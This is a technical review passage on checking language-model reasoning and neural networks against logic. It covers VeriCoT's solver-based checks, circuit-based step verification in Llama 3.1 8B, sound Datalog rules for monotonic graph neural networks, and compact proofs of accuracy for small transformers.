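Their method finds the triple in Freebase that best matches each written step. It then checks that each step starts where the previous one ended and that the chain reaches the right answer. They call a chain "faithful" if it passes, but this tests the content of the steps, not how the model reached its answer.

The matching can go wrong. Each triple gets this score:

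score = (similarity of the sentences + match of first entity + match of second entity) / 3

A perfect match on any part scores 1, and the method treats a step as false if its best score is below 0.7. If both names match perfectly, the sentences need a similarity of only 0.1 for the step to pass. "Jeremy Bieber is the brother of Jaxon Bieber" would therefore almost certainly pass by matching the second triple, although it gives the wrong relation.

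The opposite mistake happens when a step is true but is one of the many facts missing from Freebase.

Even a perfectly matched path may not prove the conclusion. Going from Justin to his father and then to his father's children also leads to his sister Jazmyn and back to Justin. To derive "brother", a Datalog rule must also require that the person is male and isn't Justin.

Nguyen and colleagues found that models often gave the right answer with a chain that failed these checks, and that the gap between correct answers and valid chains was wider for larger models. They suggest that larger models may recall more of the answers without reasoning. They tested models from 2023, so the size of the gap may be quite different now.

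### Translating steps into logic

A solver can check whether a conclusion follows, but it needs the steps in a formal language. In Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, a language model does the translation and an automated solver called Z3 checks the result. For Dallas, the translation could look like this:

```
Dallas is in Texas.                  inState(dallas, texas)
The capital of Texas is Austin.      capital(texas, austin)
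So Austin is the capital of the      stateCapital(dallas, austin)
state containing Dallas.
```

For each step, the solver tests whether the new statement follows from those already accepted or contradicts them. If it does neither, the language model looks for a missing premise in the question, a source document or common sense. The third step here needs a general rule linking a city's state to that state's capital. VeriCoT rejects a step if it finds a contradiction, can't find enough premises, or can't translate the sentence.

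A correct solver can still accept a false conclusion if the translation into logic is wrong. Suppose a model writes "Houston was the capital of Texas in 1837", which is true. If the translation drops the date, it becomes capital(texas, houston), and the solver can correctly derive that Houston is the capital of the state containing Dallas. A false premise, such as "the largest city in a state is its capital", would have the same effect. VeriCoT uses another language model to look for unacceptable premises, but that model can also make mistakes.

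Missing premises can also change the solver's verdict. In an example from Feng and colleagues, Charlie was born in 2005, and a step says that he is at most 18 in 2023. To support it, VeriCoT adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their year of birth. If the step had said "at most 15", the solver could only report that it doesn't follow. Feng and colleagues say the added premise would contradict it, but an age of 14 satisfies both limits. To find a contradiction, the solver would also need the premise that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023.

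Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on reasoning written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Questions | Chains that pass | Right answers among chains that pass | Right answers overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

On the logic puzzles, passing VeriCoT's check is good evidence that a chain's answer is right, but in biomedicine it adds little. An answer isn't much more likely to be wrong because its chain failed. On the tax questions, about five out of six right answers came with chains that didn't pass. Some of those chains probably contained mistakes, but others may have failed only because VeriCoT couldn't translate a step or find a premise.

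VeriCoT would accept the professor chain from the start of this section, since the conclusion follows from true facts. Letting the solver produce the answer can provide both validity and a limited kind of faithfulness. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates the question into a Python or Datalog program, and running the program gives the answer. The program actually derives the answer from the formal facts, although it doesn't show how the model chose them.

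### Detecting errors from the model's computation

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) use a model's internal computation to predict whether a written step is right. For each step that Llama 3.1 8B writes, their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), makes an attribution graph, which traces influence between readable features. It then reduces the graph to measurements such as the number of active features, how strongly they are active, how densely they are connected and how uncertain the model is about the next token. A classifier learns which measurements tend to go with mistakes.

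The researchers used logical expressions made of "true" and "false", arithmetic expressions, and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. For the first two tasks, they kept a label only if a program and a larger language model agreed on it. For the word problems, they relied on the larger model's labels and reviewed a subset by hand. They discarded everything after the first mistake in a chain, because it is unclear whether a correct calculation with a wrong number should count as right.

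The AUROC in the table is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives 50%. The baselines included the model's confidence in its output and probes trained on its hidden states.

| Task | Steps | Wrong steps | Best baseline, AUROC | CRV, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical expressions | 126,624 | 0.2% | 58.8% | 75.9% |
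| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 76.5% | 92.5% |
| Word problems | 8,737 | 6.6% | 62.6% | 70.2% |

CRV beat every baseline, but it would still raise many false alarms because mistakes are rare. To catch 95% of the wrong steps in arithmetic, it has to flag 37% of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 steps, it would catch about 114 of the 120 wrong ones and flag nearly 3,700 correct ones. On word problems, it would have to flag about 80% of the correct steps to catch the same share of wrong ones.

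The classifier also transferred poorly between tasks. It scored 57.0% on word problems when trained on arithmetic, and 55.1% on arithmetic when trained on word problems. Training on all three tasks raised these scores to 70.6% on word problems and 90.5% on arithmetic, close to or slightly above those of the specialised classifiers. So one classifier can handle several kinds of mistake, but there is little reason to expect it to recognise a kind it wasn't trained on.

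Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct two mistakes. In 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14, then multiplied by 7 too early. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers traced the problem to a strongly active feature associated with multiplication in the last layer. When they set this feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. In −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model answered −42, and strengthening a multiplication feature changed this to the correct answer, −41. These are two selected cases, so they show such repairs are possible but not how often they would work.

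Although CRV uses the model's internal activity, it predicts whether a step is correct, not whether the explanation is faithful. If a model used a memorised link to answer "Austin" and then wrote a correct chain through Texas, a perfect CRV would mark every step as correct. Nobody knows how well the actual CRV would do on such a chain, because none of the three tasks tests multi-hop facts recalled from the model's weights.

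## Can a network be proved to follow a set of logical rules?

Researchers can prove that some restricted kinds of graph neural network obey a given Datalog rule on every possible set of facts. A solver that checks written reasoning can't show this, because it checks only one chain at a time. But the proofs need restrictions that ordinary training doesn't impose, and language models are far from meeting them.

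### Passing messages along links

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a knowledge graph as input and predicts facts that are missing from it. Each entity starts with a vector that encodes simple facts about it, such as whether it is a person. In each layer, every entity gathers the vectors of its neighbours, the entities it has links to, and updates its own vector v:

new v = ReLU(b + A·v + Σ Bᵣ·(sum of the neighbours' vectors along relation r))

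The sum Σ runs over all relations. Training determines A, b and a separate matrix Bᵣ for each relation, so a message from a child can have a different effect from a message from an employer. ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. After the last layer, each number in the vector stands for a possible fact about the entity, and the network predicts that fact if the number reaches a threshold.

Information moves one link per layer. After one layer, Ann's vector can reflect that she has a child, Ben, and after two, that Ben has children. A two-layer network can therefore use chains of at most two hops.

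TransE learns a separate vector for each entity, so it has no vector for a person who was missing from its training data. A GNN computes Ann's vector from her links, so it can also run on a new family. It gives the same vector to any two people with the same starting facts and the same surroundings, whatever their names. We can therefore prove statements about a GNN that hold for every dataset.

### What a proof has to cover

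*Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) calls a rule sound for a network if, on every dataset, the network predicts every fact that the rule derives. A set of rules is complete if, on every dataset, it derives every fact that the network predicts. A set that is both sound and complete is equivalent to the network and accounts for all of its predictions, whereas a single sound rule may account for only a few.

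A rule can be sound for a network and still be false. For example, if a network predicts that everyone has a grandchild, the rule "if x is a person, then x has a grandchild" is sound for it. Soundness also depends only on the network's outputs, so a rule can be sound even if the network doesn't work through the rule's steps. Several papers call an equivalent set of rules "faithful", but in this sense the word doesn't mean that the rules explain how the model reached its answer.

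### Rules that leave out the counting

Some earlier networks came with a method for extracting their rules. *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017) introduced Neural LP, which learns weights for chains of relations. A simple procedure then turns the chains with high weights into Datalog rules.

*Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, 2022) showed that these rules can differ from what the model computes, because Neural LP adds up the weights of all the chains it finds. In the paper's example, each two-hop chain between two entities contributes 0.5, and the model predicts a new link if the total exceeds 0.75. The model therefore predicts nothing from one chain, but it predicts the link when two chains through different bridge entities bring the total to 1.0.

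The procedure keeps a rule only if its weight is above a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.75 discards this rule, which leaves the model's prediction from two chains unexplained. A cut-off of 0.4 keeps the rule, which then derives links that the model does not predict, because only one chain supports them. No other Datalog program can match this model either. A rule could require one chain through y₁ and another through y₂, but standard Datalog lets y₁ and y₂ be the same entity, so one chain would satisfy both conditions.

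In *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in DRUM, a successor to Neural LP. They describe a model that diagnoses Alice with flu only if she has been in contact with at least two flu patients. A doctor who read the rule "contact with a flu patient means flu" would wrongly expect the model to diagnose her after one contact.

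The mismatch was large in practice. Tena Cucala and colleagues set the cut-off high enough to guarantee soundness, then measured what share of Neural LP's predictions the extracted rules could derive. The share was often below 3% on data from Freebase and NELL, another large knowledge graph, and typically 5–30% on data from WordNet.

They fixed this by changing the model to use the strongest chain instead of the total. The same procedure then always extracts an equivalent set of rules, and the changed model predicted missing facts about as well as the original. Wang and colleagues kept the counting and instead extended the rules with conditions such as "y₁ and y₂ are different". This gives an equivalent set of rules for any DRUM model, but extracting it can take too long to be practical, so they also proposed restricted versions of DRUM.

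### Testing a rule on a tiny dataset

We can check a proposed rule against a GNN if the network is monotonic, meaning that adding facts never removes a prediction, even though a GNN has no list of weighted chains to read off. A GNN that sums the vectors of each node's neighbours is monotonic if A and Bᵣ contain no negative numbers.

Take a two-layer network that should predict who has a grandchild. Everyone starts with the number 1. In the first layer, each person's new number is 2 times the sum of their children's numbers. In the second layer, it is 0.5 times that sum. The network predicts "has a grandchild" if the final number is at least 1. For Ann, her child Ben and Ben's children, Cara and Dan, it computes:

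| Person | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | Has a grandchild? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | Yes |
| Ben | 1 | 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 | 0.5 × (0 + 0) = 0 | No |
| Cara | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Dan | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

The network is right about this family. To find out whether it always obeys the rule "if x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z, then x has a grandchild", we can turn the rule's premises into a dataset of two facts:

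```
parent(a, b).
parent(b, c).
```

Here b gets 2 × 1 = 2 in the first layer, and a gets 0.5 × 2 = 1 in the second. That reaches the threshold, so the network predicts that a has a grandchild.

The rule as written doesn't require x, y and z to be different people, so we also have to test the cases where some of them are the same person, such as parent(a, b) with parent(b, a). There are five patterns in total, and a gets at least 1 in all of them.

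These five small tests are enough to prove that the network follows the rule on every dataset, however large. Wherever the rule's premises hold, the data contains one of the five patterns with different names. The names make no difference to the network, so those facts alone would give the person a value of at least 1. Any other facts can only raise that value or leave it unchanged, so the network still makes the prediction.

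If a test fails, the tiny dataset is a counterexample. Suppose the second layer multiplied by 0.3 instead of 0.5. Ann would get 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the network would still classify her correctly. But a person with only one grandchild would get 0.6, so the rule would be unsound. Like the flu model, this network would need two chains.

### Accurate networks with no sound rules

Ordinary training produces negative weights, which can reverse a prediction. Suppose the second layer of the original network also subtracted 0.1 for each of a person's friends. Ann's number is 2, so with 11 friends it would fall to 0.9, and the network would no longer predict that she has a grandchild. Enough friends would bring any person's number below the threshold. Every rule that concludes "has a grandchild" is then unsound, because a dataset can satisfy the rule's premises and still give the person enough friends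 to prevent the prediction.

Morris and colleagues turned this argument into a test. For each output of a network, they look for a pattern of extra facts that lowers the output without limit as more copies are added. If they find one, no Datalog rule with that output as its conclusion can be sound.

They applied the test to R-GCN (relational graph convolutional network), one of the most widely used GNNs for knowledge graphs. To create some of the datasets, they applied simple rules such as "if x has relation R to y, then x has relation S to y" to a knowledge graph and added the resulting facts. R-GCN classified 99.66% of the test facts correctly on one of these datasets. But on every dataset, all of the outputs failed the test, so the trained networks had no sound rules.

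R-GCN may still have learned something about the rules. Soundness requires a network to follow a rule on every possible dataset, and the counterexamples may need far more links of one kind than any real graph contains, so a network could follow a rule on every realistic graph and still fail this requirement. But the result does show that a network with near-perfect accuracy may not follow even a one-step rule on every dataset. Morris and colleagues also analysed a version of R-GCN that adds up neighbours' vectors, while the original design can average them, and they left out the scoring function that often turns R-GCN's vectors into predictions.

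### What removing the negative weights costs

The obvious remedy is to set every negative weight to 0 after each training step. When Morris and colleagues did this with WordNet data containing planted symmetry rules ("if x has relation R to y, then y has relation R to x"), all these rules became sound and accuracy rose from 99% to 100%.

Two papers tested the same restriction on other designs. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) covers networks that take the largest value among the neighbours and then score pairs of entities. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) covers networks that average the neighbours. The table gives accuracy with ordinary weights, then with non-negative weights. The results in the middle column use full-matrix scoring.

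| Data | Sum | Largest value, with scoring | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WordNet, planted symmetry rules | 99.0% → 100% | 96.1% → 94.3% | 99.4% → 100% |
| WordNet, planted one-step rules, some with exceptions | 89.0% → 66.9% | Not tested | 86.2% → 71.6% |
| WordNet, planted longer rules, plus rules with exceptions | 83.3% → 62.7% | 78.0% → 73.2% | Not tested |
| WordNet benchmark | 94.0% → 95.2% | 91.5% → 95.8% | 93.7% → 95.5% |
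| Freebase benchmark | 68.4% → 75.0% | 58.8% → 91.0% | 68.7% → 71.8% |
| NELL benchmark | 60.4% → 91.9% | 58.9% → 70.6% | 75.2% → 93.4% |

Monotonic networks lose the most accuracy when the data contains rules with exceptions, such as "x can drive y's car unless y has sold it". They can't learn these rules, because adding a fact never cancels one of their predictions. In 2024, Morris and colleagues also tried a compromise that removed only some of the weights. As they removed more, they generally found a larger number of sound rules, but accuracy on these datasets fell.

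The monotonic network's large accuracy gains on the benchmarks don't show that it learned more about the facts. In the Freebase test with full-matrix scoring, the ordinary network accepted 96.5% of the true facts but also a great many false ones, which suggests that its threshold was too low. On the validation data, where the researchers chose the threshold, the ordinary network separated true facts from false ones much better than the monotonic network did. The researchers suspect that ordinary networks overfit.

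### Losing track of the bridge entity

The 2024 networks could predict a link between two entities only if some fact in the data already mentioned both of them, so they could never infer that Ann is Cara's grandparent from the two parent facts alone. A scoring function removes this limit because it can score a link between any two entities using their final vectors.

Some scoring functions cannot be monotonic. TransE and RotatE measure a distance, which involves subtracting one entity's vector from the other's, so raising a number in a vector can lower the score. DistMult and full-matrix scoring are monotonic if their weights are non-negative. Because DistMult gives a link the same score in both directions, a sound rule that concludes "x is a parent of y" stays sound if its conclusion is changed to "y is a parent of x".

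Multi-hop facts raise a more serious problem. Suppose the data contains two unrelated families. Ann is the parent of Ben, who is the parent of Cara, and Eve is the parent of Finn, who is the parent of Gus. Cara and Gus have identical surroundings, so the network gives them identical vectors. Any scoring function must then give Ann and Gus the same score as Ann and Cara, so if the network predicts that Ann is Cara's grandparent, it also wrongly predicts that she is Gus's.

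Morris and colleagues prove a general version of this for monotonic networks that take the largest value. If a rule that joins two relations at a bridge entity is sound, so is a looser rule, such as one that replaces the bridge entity with two unconnected entities. The network can check that Ann has a child and that Cara has a parent, but not that Ann's child is Cara's parent. Other GNNs avoid the problem by marking one starting entity, such as Ann, and recomputing all the vectors for her. The mark can reach Cara but not Gus. However, Morris and colleagues say that existing work provides no way to extract equivalent rules from these networks.

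Averaging loses even more. Morris and Horrocks prove that if the grandchild rule is sound for a network that averages with non-negative weights, so is the rule "if x has a child, then x has a grandchild". If Ann has one child who has children and a million who don't, the grandchild rule still applies, so the network must predict that she has a grandchild. But the average over her children is almost the same as if none of them had children. As the number of childless children grows, the output approaches the value for a person whose only child is childless. That value must therefore reach the threshold too.

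This argument depends on the network accepting values exactly at the threshold. If it accepted only values above the threshold, the grandchild rule could be sound even if the simpler rule were not.

Any single prediction of an averaging network can still be explained with a sound rule that limits how many neighbours an entity has. For example, the condition "x has exactly one child, and that child has a child" excludes cases where x has many other children. But on data about a university, these rules had an average of 25 conditions, which is a lot for a person to read.

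### Sound rules that are absurd

On the same university data, a network that averaged with non-negative weights got 91.5% of the test facts right. Morris and Horrocks then extracted its sound rules and found one that labels everything a publication, with no conditions. They trace this to publications having no incoming links in the data. Since publications received no messages, the network had to give the label to an entity it had no information about, and because its weights were non-negative, no message could remove the label.

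Other rules were reasonable in only one direction. One network had learned that research assistants are graduate students, but also that all graduate students are research assistants. On Freebase, the averaging networks had about 29 rules with no conditions. None of this was visible in the accuracy scores.

A large number of sound rules isn't a sign of quality, either. With one scoring function on NELL data, nearly all of the 980 possible one-condition rules were sound because the network predicted almost everything. It accepted every true fact in the test, but only 52% of the facts it accepted were true.

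### Why language models are harder

None of this transfers directly to a language model. Many of its weights are negative, so extra text can reverse an answer. Users often want this. If a user writes that Dallas is in Texas and then corrects the statement, the model should change its answer.

Attention would be a problem even without negative weights. The attention weights in a head add up to 1, so every token that receives attention leaves less for the others, much as the childless children lower Ann's average. The amount of attention also depends on the content of the tokens, a complication that doesn't arise in the GNN proofs.

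The number of candidate rules is another obstacle. The Freebase benchmark has fewer than 200 relations, but Morris and colleagues checked only rules with one condition because there were too many with two. A language model has no fixed list of relations, and people can describe each relation in many ways.

Free text also undermines the tiny-dataset test. A knowledge graph is a set of facts with a definite meaning, so "every dataset that contains these facts" is precise, but nobody has defined "every text that states that Dallas is in Texas" as precisely. The GNNs above make the same inferences whatever the entities are called, whereas a language model uses the name "Dallas" in the prompt to recall "Austin" from its weights. A test with invented names could at most show how the model handles facts in its prompt.

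### Proofs about small transformers

The closest work on transformers proves weaker claims about much smaller models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP blocks, to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

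One way to prove this is to run a model on every input, which takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. The researchers looked for shorter proofs based on how the models work. They found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies what it attends to. If the input contains one 40 and three 39s, the 40 gets roughly 3.4 / (3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention. This is just enough for the right answer, so a proof must handle near ties carefully.

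| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat attention and copying separately, and consider three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the regular pattern in the attention | 2 million | 70.2% |

The models are equally accurate in all three rows, and only the guarantee differs. A short proof doesn't examine every detail of the weights, so it has to assume that whatever it leaves unexplained reduces accuracy as much as possible. Some short proofs that handled the unexplained parts crudely guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to extending such proofs to larger models, because worst-case errors grow from one component to the next, even when the actual errors are small.

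These guarantees also differ from a sound rule because they only give a lower bound on a model's accuracy over a finite set of inputs. They don't prove that a model always outputs the largest number, and most of these models probably don't.

Later researchers proved similar bounds for transformers that do modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face) and more general operations of the same kind. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), more detailed explanations of these models gave better bounds, so the bounds can also measure how good an explanation is. The paper identifies writing the proofs as the main bottleneck, because people had written them by hand.

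Other projects automate part of the work. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes a method by Hadad and colleagues that searches for a circuit, a small part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. The method proves that the circuit agrees with the whole model throughout a region of inputs, but it works only on small models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a symbolic program on a stated set of inputs. If they differ, the solver can return a counterexample. The paper also replaces a circuit's attention mechanism with a symbolic program. It does not claim to verify whole language models.

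*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026) can handle pretrained transformers because it proves much less. For a given input, it proves that some feature of the attention, such as which tokens a head attends to most, stays the same under limited changes to that input. For the Dallas prompt, such a certificate could guarantee that a head keeps attending to "Dallas", but it would not show that the model then retrieves Texas or that its answer follows from the two facts.
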